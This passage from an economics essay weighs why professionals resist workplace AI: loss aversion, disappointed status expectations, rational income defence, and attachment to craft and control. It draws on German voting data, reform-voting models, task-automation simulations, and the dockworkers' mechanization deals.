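The difference between low and high earners looks like loss aversion with colleagues' pay as the reference point, so the experiment also lends some support to the first explanation. But the difference depends partly on which colleagues are used for comparison. When the economists compared professors' pay with the median for their whole campus, those above it did become more satisfied.

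Because rank matters so much, an AI tool that lets a junior developer overtake a senior one could cause more resentment than an equal pay cut for everyone, even if the tool raised average pay. But the low-paid staff in California responded by thinking about leaving, which is different from opposing a change at work.

### Disappointed expectations in Germany

Kurer and van Staalduinen devised a measure called status discordance, which involves a longer-lasting comparison. Their data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed the same households for decades. They measured status with an international index that scores each occupation from roughly 20 to 90, based on the typical education and income of its workers.

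To predict each person's status, they used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and averages their answers. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether the father had a degree or what grades the person had at 15. The program learned from earlier years of the survey which backgrounds tended to lead to which occupations. Kurer and van Staalduinen then applied it to people surveyed in 2018:

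status discordance = predicted status − status reached

A person with a predicted score of 60 who works in an occupation with a score of 45 has a discordance of 15, which is a shortfall. Someone who does better than predicted has a negative discordance. The standard deviation of discordance was 15.5 points, and about as many people fell short as did better. Shortfalls were more common among men, people without degrees, people from migrant families, those who had lived in East Germany, and those who had never left the place where they grew up.

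Kurer and van Staalduinen used only fathers' occupations because the data on mothers had too many gaps, but they got the same main results from the smaller group for whom they had both parents' occupations.

They checked the measure in two ways. First, people with a larger shortfall were less satisfied with their lives. A one standard deviation difference in discordance went with a 0.10 standard deviation difference in present satisfaction, compared with 0.06 for income. Second, some respondents had joined the survey at 17 and named the job they hoped to have. For 409 of them, Kurer and van Staalduinen subtracted the status each had reached from the status of that job, and the result correlated strongly with the calculated discordance. This check is weaker than it looks because both measures subtract the same status reached, so a person who ends up in a low-status job will tend to score high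 on both, whatever they had hoped for at 17.

The main analysis compared discordance with how people voted in the 2017 federal election and whether they felt close to any party. It controlled for age, sex, education, income, employment, region and other factors. The table shows the results rescaled to a one-standard-deviation increase in the shortfall.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
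| Did not vote | +1.1 |
| Felt close to no party | +2.2 |
| Voted for a radical party | +1.8 |
| Voted for a mainstream party | −2.7 |

These effects are modest but not trivial, since only about 14 percent voted for a radical party. Support for the main radical-right party, the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), rose by 1.3 points, while support for the radical-left party, Die Linke, rose by a statistically insignificant 0.3. Discordance predicted radical-right voting better than income or age did, but much less well than education.

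The link held mainly for men. Among women, a shortfall had no clear effect on voting for either radical party. Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that women's prospects were improving in general, which may have made individual disappointments easier to bear, and that many women may have compared themselves with their mothers.

Education and family background seem to affect which party disappointed people support. Among people without a degree, a shortfall of one standard deviation went with 2.5 points more support for the AfD, compared with 1.0 point among graduates. The same shortfall went with slightly less support for Die Linke among non-graduates and 0.8 points more among graduates. But the differences between graduates and non-graduates are not statistically significant at the usual level.

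The evidence is firmer for fathers' status. Among people whose fathers had high-status jobs, a shortfall was associated with 1.4 points more support for Die Linke, while among those whose fathers had low-status jobs it was associated with slightly less support. The disappointed child of a doctor or lawyer is probably the closest match in these data to a threatened professional. If such people want to change the economic system rather than bring back an older one, they might be more likely to demand a share of the profits from AI than a ban on it.

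### What the German data leave open

Kurer and van Staalduinen followed families over time to predict status, but they measured voting at a single election. They therefore can't show that disappointment caused the votes. Poor health, for instance, could hold back a career and also keep someone away from the polls.

A second problem is that discordance is predicted status minus status reached, so no analysis can vary the gap while holding both parts constant. Kurer and van Staalduinen controlled for income and education but not for occupational status. Some of the effect could therefore come from having a low-status job rather than from disappointed expectations.

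Discordance is also, by definition, the error in the program's prediction, which was typically about 15 points. It therefore includes the effects of everything about a person that was missing from the program's data, such as talent, luck and taste. For example, a lawyer's daughter who happily chose to work in a theatre may count as disappointed.

A person's background may also be a poor guide to what they expected. *How Unexpected Success Shapes Attitudes* (Hvidkjær, 2024), a student's working paper, used a survey that asked Danish children in 1968, at about 14, how far they would go in education. About seven in ten expected to go further than their better-educated parent had. Kurer and van Staalduinen partly avoid this problem because they predict how people from a given background usually fare, rather than assuming that children will match their fathers. But a boom in one profession can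 raise hopes far above what family history would predict. If a similar program had predicted $75,000 for the graduate whose parents earned $60,000, the graduate would count as a success for beating the prediction by $10,000, while feeling $35,000 short of what they had expected.

The study provides even less direct evidence about technology. Kurer and van Staalduinen name automation among the reasons why upward mobility has slowed, but they did not measure how much it affected people's jobs or what people thought of it. A vote for the AfD or Die Linke does not show that the voter opposes technology. Their status index would also miss the kind of decline that many professionals fear from AI. It gives every member of an occupation the same score, so software developers who stay in the occupation but lose half their pay have the same measured status as before.

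### Where the two explanations part

The two explanations largely agree while the graduate's expectation of $120,000 is still recent. With the values used earlier for Kőszegi and Rabin's model (η = 1 and λ = 2), the sense of loss from earning $85,000 after expecting $120,000 is 70 (in thousands). It falls to zero once the graduate comes to expect $85,000.

On the second explanation, the dissatisfaction need not fade. The graduate can be completely used to living on $85,000 and still believe that the degree should have led to $120,000. The gap can even widen as pay rises. If the graduate earns $105,000 after ten years, but the expected career would by then have paid $160,000, the shortfall has grown from $35,000 to $55,000 despite regular raises. Seeing friends from the course can be a reminder of it. How far people get used to a lower income or status is a question for evidence, but on this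 account the graduate would also have to give up the idea of being owed more.

The explanations also differ on who should object. If people resist because they feel a loss relative to what they recently expected, a company could win over much of its staff by guaranteeing their present salaries. That guarantee would do nothing for a graduate who never had the salary they trained for. Under the second explanation, people near the start of a career could be as hostile as those with the most to lose, even if they are not loss-averse.

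Expectations can change between generations. Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that people who grow up with poorer prospects will probably expect less, so the present disappointment may pass. Students who choose computing after years of gloomy forecasts may feel that nobody promised them anything. In that case, the people who feel aggrieved would mainly be those who trained just before the forecasts changed.

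This persistence makes the second explanation harder to test. If someone is still angry after ten years, a researcher can always find an old promise to explain it. A fair test would record what students expect when they enrol and follow them into work. If the explanation is right, then of two graduates with the same pay, history and prospects, the one who had expected $120,000 should be more hostile to AI years later than the one who had expected $85,000. This prediction assumes that the disappointed graduate blames AI for the shortfall, but they could as easily blame the university, the government or a bad choice of degree.

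## The third explanation: workers rationally defend their income

A developer who is neither loss-averse nor disappointed may still fight a technology because it will cost them a great deal of money. They compare what they would earn with the technology and without it, and oppose it if they would earn more without it. This explanation assumes less about psychology than the others do, so the others are needed only for resistance it doesn't explain.

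### What a pay cut is worth today

Suppose AI lowers the developer's salary from $180,000 to $160,000 for the remaining 15 years of a career. The lost pay adds up to $300,000, but a dollar lost in ten years matters less than one lost now, because a dollar in hand can earn interest in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the loss has a present value of:

$20,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $208,000

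The developer would need about $208,000 in the bank today to replace the missing pay. Someone with 35 years left to work would need $327,000, and someone with five years left would need $87,000.

The cut would be so large that even a modest chance of preventing it is valuable. Union dues of $2,000 a year for the same 15 years have a present value of about $21,000, so they would be worth paying if they made the cut 10 percentage points less likely. But one member's dues hardly change the odds, so a purely selfish developer would let colleagues pay. Self-interest is therefore a better explanation for wanting the union to win than for joining it.

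Skill is also a risky asset because it is hard to diversify. A person with $208,000 in one company's shares can sell some and buy others, but a developer can't trade some of their programming experience for training in dentistry. The economist Lukas Freund, quoted by McKay (2026) in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, suggests that changing jobs may still be easier for people who chose their work partly because they are good at learning.

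A person with all their wealth in one skill has good reason to be cautious. In the earlier example, the developer voted on a reorganisation with an even chance of raising the salary to $205,000 or lowering it to $160,000. Loss aversion led the developer to vote against it, but ordinary risk aversion could do the same. If the usefulness of income grows with its logarithm, the gamble is worth as much as a certain $181,100, and the developer accepts. Under a more cautious assumption, also common in economics, the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income. The gamble is then worth only $179,700, and the developer refuses. A single "no" vote is therefore not enough to distinguish loss aversion from ordinary risk aversion.

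### How a majority can reject a change that would help it

Workers don't need to be risk-averse to resist change. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a majority can rationally vote against a change that would leave most of them better off, if some of them don't know whether they will gain.

Imagine a company in which 100 workers vote on a new technology. Of these, 49 know that they will each gain $5,000. Among the other 51, two will gain $5,000 and 49 will lose $1,000, but nobody knows which two. Each of the 51 therefore expects, on average, to lose:

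(49 × $1,000 − 2 × $5,000) ÷ 51 ≈ $765

Although nobody in the example has made a mistake, all 51 vote against, and the company gives up a change worth $206,000 in total. If everyone had known their own result, the two lucky workers would have changed sides and the proposal would have passed 51 to 49.

Uncertainty can also lead workers to make the opposite error and approve a change that will hurt most of them. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, converted here into dollars, 10 workers know that they will gain $3,000. The remaining 90 know only that 20 of them will gain $3,000 and 70 will lose $670. Each of the 90 expects to gain about $146, so everyone votes in favour. Over time, however, uncertainty favours the status quo. The 70 can see that they have lost and can vote to reverse the change, whereas workers who reject a good proposal don't learn who would have gained, so they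 go on rejecting it.

In Fernandez and Rodrik's full model, the uncertainty comes from the cost of changing jobs. Workers who want to move to a growing industry must first pay for something like training, and only then find out how hard the move will be for them. A developer considering retraining as a product manager faces a similar problem, because the only sure way to find out whether it will work is to try.

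Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, and then became its strongest defenders. Alesina and Passarelli describe the same pattern with the Affordable Care Act, but explain it by a shift in the reference point. A change from opposition to support after a reform is therefore poor evidence for loss aversion unless researchers also know what people expected to gain.

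Later work changes parts of the argument. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the original article, points out that people who have moved into the activities a reform favours will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full information beforehand. Unpopular changes may therefore last longer than Fernandez and Rodrik's example implies. *Political Risk Aversion* (Valderrama, 2009) finds that uncertainty favours the status quo even when voters can't reverse their decision. This may be closer to what happens with AI, since a company that has dismissed half its staff can't easily rehire them.

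Compensation could solve the problem in the example. If the 49 certain winners each paid $1,000 into a fund for the losers, each would still gain $4,000, and each of the other 51 would expect to gain about $196. Fernandez and Rodrik acknowledge that such payments would remove the obstacle, but note that economists usually assume they are unavailable. The workers would also have to trust that the winners would pay.

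### Who loses when AI takes over a task

Professionals who know what they are good at may be able to guess whether they will gain from automation. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) treats a job as a bundle of tasks, all of which the worker has to do. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others. Pay then falls for people who were best at the automated task and rises for people who were better at the rest.

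Suppose two legal assistants each earn $60,000 and divide their time equally between processing documents and dealing with clients. One is 50 percent more productive with documents than with clients, and the other is the reverse. If AI takes over the documents, the model predicts that the document specialist's pay will fall to about $49,000 and the client specialist's will rise to about $73,500, so only the document specialist has a reason to resist. These figures exclude any effect on the occupation as a whole.

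To estimate these effects for the United States, Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 descriptions of work tasks into 38 groups and used a language model to judge how much time workers in each occupation spend on each group. They inferred people's skills from their wages and job choices in a long-running survey. They then simulated what would happen if AI completely took over "processing and analyzing records".

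Average pay rose in the most exposed occupations, but the people who had worked in them before the change lost on average. The averages differ because the workforce changed:

- Workers who were especially good with records left for other jobs and earned less.
- Workers who were better at coordination or dealing with customers stayed and earned more.
- Newcomers whose weakness with records had kept them out gained the most.

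A rise in average pay is therefore no proof that the original workers were wrong to object.

In a revised version, Freund and Mann (2026) automate part of every task, depending on its exposure to AI, and let prices adjust. Moderate exposure now helps workers on average, while high exposure harms them. The largest gains and the largest losses both occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Freund and Mann call the losers in this group "trapped", because their most likely alternative jobs use similar skills and so lose value too. The return to analytical skill falls, while the returns to social skill and skilled manual work rise. If that is right, analysts and developers have better grounds for concern than most workers.

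Both versions are projections, and they differ on whether the biggest losers leave or stay. The 2025 model lets workers change occupation freely, so only 18 percent stay in the same one from one year to the next, compared with 63 percent in the survey. This probably exaggerates the gains to newcomers. The model also holds skills fixed, which rules out retraining and limits the projection to about three to five years. The exposure ratings date from 2023, and AI can now do much more. The exact wage figures are harder to test than the prediction that people in the same occupation will disagree according to their strengths.

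### Withholding knowledge from an AI system

Workers who expect to lose from a technology can try to slow it down by refusing to help train it. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested whether American workers would refuse if they knew how companies train AI. They recruited 1,039 full-time workers on the survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to watch one of two videos, each about two minutes long.

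Both videos truthfully described AI handling customer service, expense reports and slide presentations. The control video described only what the systems could do, and ended by saying that they might be able to replicate some of the viewer's tasks. The other video explained that AI could learn these tasks from recordings of workers, including the mouse movements of someone filing expenses and the style of a consultant making slides. It ended by saying that the data viewers produced every day could teach AI some of their skills. Both videos therefore raised the threat of automation, but only the video about learning from workers gave viewers a reason to think that hiding their methods might help.

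Cullen and colleagues then asked whether people would document their work, give a recorded demonstration, accept more monitoring, or hand over relevant private messages and AI prompts. An index of unwillingness was 35 percent higher, in relative terms, among those who had watched the video about worker data. For each item, only a minority of either group was unwilling. The difference between the groups was statistically significant at the 5 percent level for only one of the five items taken individually.

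Most of these answers are stated intentions, which people may not act on. Workers who had seen the video about data were also more likely to say that they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that overall difference was not statistically significant. To get closer to real behaviour, Cullen and colleagues asked their subjects, who earned money from surveys, for permission to use their answers to train an AI system that could replace survey-takers. Nearly everyone agreed, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3 percent. The video also raised the price people asked for a longer training survey by $13, though this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was $4 when the question included a reminder that others might do it for less.

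The experiment is good evidence that people's stated willingness to share knowledge depends on what they think their employer will do with it. It is weaker evidence about their motive, because a worker may withhold a method to protect future pay or out of anger that the company recorded it without asking.

#### Who owns the data

Cullen and colleagues also use a bargaining model to show why withholding can be rational. In the model, workers do their jobs in one period, and the company uses records of their work to train an AI system for the next. The better the system, the less the company loses if salary negotiations with a worker fail, so the worker can't demand as much.

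For example, suppose three equally skilled workers each produce $100,000 per period and receive half of whatever they add to the company's output. Without AI, each earns $50,000. If an AI system trained on any one of them can produce $60,000 in each position, a worker adds only $40,000 and earns $20,000. The table also shows the case where the system can produce $120,000, more than a worker can. The table assumes that workers have hidden nothing.

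| Who owns the work data | Pay in the second period if AI produces $60,000 | Pay in the second period if AI produces $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no AI | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The company | $20,000 | $0 |
| Each worker individually | $20,000 | $0 |
| The workers collectively | $50,000 | $60,000 |

Individual ownership does not help in this example because the three workers know the same things. If one refuses to sell, the company can train the system on the other two, so no worker can charge for their data. When the workers bargain together, the company would have neither workers nor AI if they failed to agree, so the workers get half of everything it produces. Individual ownership would work better for someone whose knowledge is unique.

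Self-interested workers can misunderstand which policy is in their interest. The survey-takers preferred individual ownership of worker data, the arrangement that may help them least. Among those who had seen the video about worker data, 64 percent supported individual ownership in the paper's chart (the text gives about 70 percent), while collective ownership and a ban on using the data each had 46 percent support.

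How much workers hide also depends on their colleagues. If everyone else has already taught the system most of what it needs, a worker gains very little by hiding what they know. But if hiding is free, each worker's knowledge improves the system, and the system never outperforms the workers, they will all hide everything. In the model, they then also produce nothing in the first period, and both they and the company end up worse off than if AI did not exist. The company might then do better by promising not to train on its workers' data.

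Collective ownership has practical problems that the model leaves out. Cullen and colleagues expect disputes between workers whose data are worth very different amounts, and note that companies would have a legal claim because the workers used company equipment and intellectual property.

### Handloom weavers and dockworkers

English handloom cotton weavers are a famous example of skilled workers whose losses were real. In Bolton, a Lancashire weaving town, a weaver's pay fell from roughly 25 shillings a week around 1800 to about 6 shillings by 1830. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, but not by nearly enough to make up for this. Power looms were only part of the cause. Pay had already fallen steeply before they became common in the 1820s, partly because plain weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up.

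The weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and Parliament refused in 1808. In 1826, crowds in Lancashire smashed about a thousand power looms. Fear for their income is enough to explain why weavers wanted protection, since they were losing most of it and nobody offered to compensate them. It explains the loom-breaking less well, because a person caught breaking a loom risked transportation to Australia for a benefit that every other weaver would share.

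Freund and Mann point out that weavers continued to work in large numbers after the power loom arrived, but spent more of their time fixing faults and keeping several looms running. In Lancashire, though, the factories mostly hired women and adolescents for this work rather than the men who had spent decades at a handloom. A prediction that weaving jobs would survive was correct, but their survival did little for the people who were weavers at the time.

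Dockworkers on the US West Coast had a stronger bargaining position, because their union's rules could stop employers from using machines efficiently. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) set out what the union would give up and what the shipping employers would pay for it. The employers gained the right to use labour-saving devices and change working methods. They no longer had to hire men they did not need or pay dockworkers to handle the same cargo several times. They could also order heavier loads where methods had changed, as long as this was safe and did not overwork anyone.

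In return, the employers paid into a fund that would total $29 million, made up of $1.5 million already collected and $5 million a year for five and a half years. The fund guaranteed a minimum number of hours' pay a week, but only to fully registered workers, and only if their hours fell because of the new methods rather than a fall in trade. If the money ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day.

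According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, roughly seven times what the workers received from the fund. Men over 62 could retire early with a bonus of $7,920. Younger workers were sharply critical, and more than a third of the members voted against the deal. This fits self-interest fairly well, because a man of 30 would work with the machines for decades and was far from qualifying for the retirement bonus.

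The agreement did not end resistance permanently. Waterfront Action, a website on the dockworkers' history, estimates that containers reduced the work needed on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. In 1971, about 15,000 dockworkers went on strike. *Wage Chronology* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) traces the dispute to containers, which had sharply reduced work and raised the question of who had the right to pack them. The strike closed the ports for a total of 134 days. It ended in 1972 with a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers and 18 hours for those in a lower registration class. The employers also agreed to a raise of 72 cents an hour, which a federal board cut to 42 cents.

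The dockworkers still have high incomes to protect. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents their employers, reports in *Contract Highlights* that full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024. According to Air Freight News (2023), resistance to automation was one reason their latest contract was delayed. Workers who earn far more than they could elsewhere have more to lose from automation, so good pay can strengthen their resistance.

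### Framing and compensation

Loss aversion and self-interest both predict that workers will oppose a pay cut, but they differ on how much the description of the cut should matter. Suppose the developer on $180,000 will earn $170,000 in five years if the company adopts AI. A manager could present this as $10,000 less than today or as $10,000 more than a gloomier forecast had predicted. A developer who cares only about the money should oppose AI equally under both descriptions, while one whose reference point shifts with the description should oppose it more under the first. Experiments on support for AI regulation can test this, but they have to give both groups the same facts, because even a perfectly rational employee may wonder why a manager mentioned the gloomier forecast.

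The accounts also imply different responses to compensation. A self-interested developer who will lose $20,000 a year for 15 years should stop objecting in return for a guaranteed $208,000 today. A loss-averse developer might not, if they consider the payment and the lower salary separately. With the values used earlier (η = 1 and λ = 2), each dollar of loss weighs one and a half times as much as a dollar of gain, so the payment would have to be about $311,000. A loss-averse developer who combined the payment and the lower salary would see no loss and would accept $208,000, as a self-interested developer would. A promise to keep salaries at their present level would not distinguish the accounts, because it would prevent both the financial loss and the feeling of loss.

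Real offers rarely provide a clean test. The dockworkers' agreement did not promise to cover every loss, and its benefits could shrink if the fund ran short. A worker who turned down such an offer might have been loss-averse, but might also have doubted that the money would last. Defenders of the self-interest account can explain almost any refusal this way, just as supporters of loss aversion can choose a convenient reference point. To prevent this, researchers need to ask people what they expect to lose and how much they trust the offer before asking whether they would accept it.

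## The fourth explanation: workers defend their craft, standing and control

A worker might refuse even a fair and trustworthy offer because money does not replace what the technology takes away. Suppose the developer on $180,000 is guaranteed that salary until retirement but must now spend the day checking AI-written code. They may still oppose the change because they enjoyed writing code, because colleagues respected them for it, or because managers made the decision without them. Under this explanation, these objections matter more to workers than income does.

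Income is secondary only for people who value the work at more than the pay they stand to lose. Suppose the developer would accept as little as $165,000 to keep writing code rather than supervise AI for $180,000. Writing code is then worth $15,000 a year to them. They would oppose AI even if it raised their salary from $180,000 to $190,000, because they would still be $5,000 worse off overall. If AI cut their salary to $160,000, they would lose the equivalent of $35,000 a year, of which $20,000 would be pay.

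### The work itself

Several programmers published essays in 2025 and 2026 about losing work they loved. In *We mourn our craft*, Lawson (2026) concedes that AI tools work and tells doubters to wait six months. Lawson objects to the job that remains, which resembles airport security, where the programmer inspects the AI's code for anything dangerous. Better tools will not remove this objection, because they leave less code to write by hand. In *The Programmer Identity Crisis*, Højberg (2025) misses the long hours spent exploring a program and solving its puzzles, and dislikes switching attention between a swarm of AI agents instead.

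Others besides these essayists report the same change. Annie Vella, an engineer who had written about the profession's identity crisis in 2025, studied how 158 professional software engineers used AI. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that the engineers saw their work shifting from creating software to verifying it. Vella calls directing AI, judging its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering work". Her finding shows how engineers' tasks have changed, but not whether they mind the change.

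Some software engineers are troubled by AI for reasons other than their job prospects. The programmer Tom Dale, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote in February 2026 that nearly every software engineer he had talked to was having some degree of mental health crisis. Many readers assumed he meant fear of losing a job, but he replied that this was only one form of it, and that others were overwhelmed by the speed of change or used AI agents compulsively.

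Programmers differ in how much the craft matters to them. Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, divides them into two groups. Members of the larger, quieter group took up coding as a stable, well-paid career that would support a family. Those in the smaller, more visible group still code for pleasure on nights and weekends, and often started in childhood. Dash expects many in the first group to lose their jobs to AI, and says those in the second may keep theirs but no longer recognise the work.

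In *Grief and the AI Split*, the web developer Les Orchard (lmorchard, 2026) similarly distinguishes people who love the craft from people who just want to make the computer do something. The two groups were hard to tell apart while everyone wrote code by hand. Orchard belongs to the second group and does not miss typing code, but grieves for the open web and worries about a changing career.

Neither Dash nor Orchard measured how many programmers belong to each group. But if Dash is right about which group is more visible, essays about craft will give a misleading picture of the profession. People who program for love are more likely to write about it in their spare time, and the majority who wanted a steady career may fit the third explanation better.

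Dash also suggests why programmers are often less hostile to AI than writers or artists. Dash argues that in creative fields AI takes the most human part of the work and leaves the drudgery, while in coding it takes the drudgery. Lawson and Højberg would dispute the claim about coding, but Dash's argument implies that professionals in equally exposed occupations could react very differently, depending on whether AI takes the tasks they like.

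### How reliance on AI looks to others

Using AI can also lower a worker's standing. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether workers use AI less when someone who matters to their career can see them doing it. Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through the online marketplace Upwork for a half-hour job that paid $10. All had experience in fields such as data annotation. They chose one of 16 labels, such as bear or bicycle, for each of 50 blurred images. An AI system then suggested a label, and they could switch to it if it differed from theirs. They knew the system was right 85 percent of the time.

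An HR specialist would rate the workers afterwards, and the company would invite 30 percent of them back at double the pay. For a random third of the workers, the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers all knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI help, so accepting good advice should not have hurt them.

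Workers whose switching was visible nevertheless relied on AI less. They switched on 26.2 percent of images, compared with 30.5 percent among the others. They were also less accurate, scoring 76.4 percent rather than 79.1 percent. The AI's own accuracy was 85 percent, which 18.5 percent of them beat, compared with 24.7 percent of the others. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no better, and the workers were no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

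Reassurance did not help. Half of the workers whose switching was visible learned that Almog had already vouched to the specialist for their good record on Upwork, and they avoided the AI just as much. Some later explained that this had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a strength to highlight in public feedback on their work. When the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement rose from 11.9 to 25.8 percent, though hard work remained the most popular choice.

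They had reason to fear a penalty. Almog had some of the returning workers rate one another, and paid them partly according to how accurate the colleagues they rated highly turned out to be. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a colleague's score by about one point, while an extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36 points. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should accept the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85 percent sure of their own. A worker who expects a penalty of 0.36 should accept it only when they are less than 49 percent sure, because 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49. Between those two levels, the worker keeps their own answer and gives up some accuracy to avoid the penalty.

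This result could reflect concern for income as well as standing, because a good rating could lead to another $20 job. Almog therefore ran a companion study on Prolific in which making a good impression earned nothing. Participants still followed the AI less when others would know, giving up a little of their expected bonus to protect their image.

Labelling blurred images is very different from practising medicine or law, but Almog cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which physicians judged peers who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills. An employer could reduce this resistance by keeping individual AI use private. But many employers now want to see staff using AI, and workers concerned about their image may then exaggerate their use, as Hale reported.

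### Who decides how the work is done

Merchant argues that people need two kinds of power to feel good about AI at work. They must be able to decide when to use it and be secure enough not to fear replacement, surveillance or worse conditions. The evidence comes from Chris Martin, an economist at Glassdoor, who analysed what employees wrote about AI in reviews of their employers. Mentions of AI rose by 240 percent between May 2025 and May 2026. The share of mentions that were positive fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent in 2026, when 53 percent were negative and 4 percent were mixed.

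The negative comments covered much more than jobs:

| Complaint | Share of critical comments |
|---|---|
| AI may replace workers | 20% |
| The employer forces staff to use AI tools | 14% |
| The company focuses on AI at the expense of its main business | 13% |
| The employer uses AI to communicate with staff or monitor them | 10% |
| The company is moving too slowly on AI | 9% |
| Managers expect too much from AI | 8% |
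| AI may disrupt or replace the company's line of business | 7% |

The complaints closest to control, about forced use and AI-run communication or monitoring, add up to 24 percent. The two about replacement and disruption add up to 27 percent. Control therefore matters about as much as job security in these reviews. But negative comments don't always show resistance, since 9 percent of the critics wanted their employer to move faster.

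Reviewers in leadership jobs were the most positive. Among sales managers, favourable comments outnumbered unfavourable ones by about two to one. Merchant argues that this is partly because an executive who uses AI to draft a memo rarely suffers for its mistakes, while an accountant has to answer for every error.

Insurance claims adjusters, who decide what an insurer should pay, were the most hostile, with 98 percent of their comments negative. Claims Journal (2026) quotes insurance reviews that complain that companies track and force AI use and that staff spend 15 to 20 minutes correcting its mistakes. It also reports a 55 percent fall in job postings for adjusters, so fear for their income could explain much of the hostility.

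Other reviews mention job insecurity too. According to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*, a quarter of the people who listed AI as a drawback mentioned layoffs in the same review. But only 21 percent of comments about AI by Generation Z women were positive, compared with 42 percent by Generation Z men. Differences in occupation and industry explained none of the gap, so something other than the type of job affects how these workers feel. Because Glassdoor's reviewers choose to write, they do not represent the whole workforce, as Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) cautions.

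*Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) also uses Glassdoor reviews, but makes a stricter comparison, between senior and junior employees in the same company, year and occupation. Senior employees mentioned AI more often and more favourably. Rank explained at least as much of the variation in how often employees mentioned AI as their occupation's exposure to AI did. This supports Merchant's view that power matters, although Keum and Wang do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The findings also do not separate control from money, because a senior lawyer can decide how the firm uses AI, but can also use it to do a junior lawyer's work and keep the savings.

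A better example of a fight over control is numerical control, which runs machine tools from programmed instructions. Keum and Wang cite David Noble's finding that its developers deliberately chose designs that moved decisions from workers to management, even when other designs were feasible. Workers who oppose a technology for this reason might accept a version that leaves those decisions with them, even without extra pay.

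### Which tasks workers would hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked workers which parts of their jobs they wanted AI to do. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 people in 104 American occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, and rated only tasks they knew. Before each rating, they had to consider how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it.

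Shao and colleagues count an average rating above 3 as a positive attitude, and 46.1 percent of tasks met that threshold. Workers firmly rejected few tasks, with only about 6 percent averaging 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69 percent of the responses that rated a task 3 or higher, was to free up time for more valuable work.

Participants gave their reasons against automation in interviews, while describing how they imagined using AI in their daily work, so these reasons do not explain why they refused any particular task. In the interviews, 28.0 percent of participants, or about 420 people, expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45.0 percent did not trust AI to be accurate or reliable, 23.0 percent feared that it would replace them, and 16.3 percent said that it lacked human qualities. This last group included people who worried about losing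 creative control or the final say. The most common objection, about quality, may have weakened since, because AI is far more capable than it was in early 2025.

The task ratings support the craft argument more directly. People were less willing to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and tasks that made them fear for their job (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, but willingness was at least as closely related to enjoyment as to job insecurity. Workers in arts, design and media wanted to automate only 17.1 percent of tasks. Several were happy for AI to manage their projects as long as it did not create the content.

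Shao and colleagues did not ask people to assume that their pay would stay the same. An illustrator who refuses to let AI draw may love drawing, but may also expect to earn less once a machine can do it.

### Is craft a respectable cover for income?

Critics of this explanation can reply that professionals talk about craft to defend their pay, because wanting limits on AI to preserve good work sounds less selfish than wanting them to preserve a $180,000 salary. Fortune (2026) suggests that workers resist AI because they seem to know it will make them poorer, citing an analysis by the investment firm Apollo that linked AI exposure to lower wages.

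The programmers' essays partly support this reply. Lawson expects people with a mortgage and a family to choose the tools, and writes of the new world, "I also don't resist it." One reader commented that they mourned the craft but mourned even harder for their family's future. In an "obituary for programming" that Willison quotes, Jeremy Scheff remembers that trickier puzzles paid more and that programmers set the strategy and timeline themselves. The job provided enjoyment, money and control together, so a person who loses it may not know which they miss most.

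But talking about craft can be risky. Willison also quotes an Apple engineer who told *The New York Times* that letting a computer write the code takes away the fun, and who asked to remain anonymous to avoid trouble at work. At a company that has embraced AI, someone who cared only about income would have good reason to keep quiet.

A stronger answer is that some objectors would accept lower pay to keep the work. Dash's smaller group, who already code unpaid at weekends, are the most likely to do so. But because they could also keep the craft as a hobby, they may be willing to give up less pay to practise it in their jobs.

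People do make such trades in other settings. The economist Scott Stern reported in 2004 that, when biologists had several job offers, employers who let them do and publish their own science tended to offer less money. In a 2017 study of applicants for call-centre jobs, Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais found that the average applicant would give up about 20 percent of their pay to avoid a schedule set by the employer at short notice. Taking a lower offer to do one's own science resembles paying for craft, and giving up pay to avoid such a schedule resembles paying for control.

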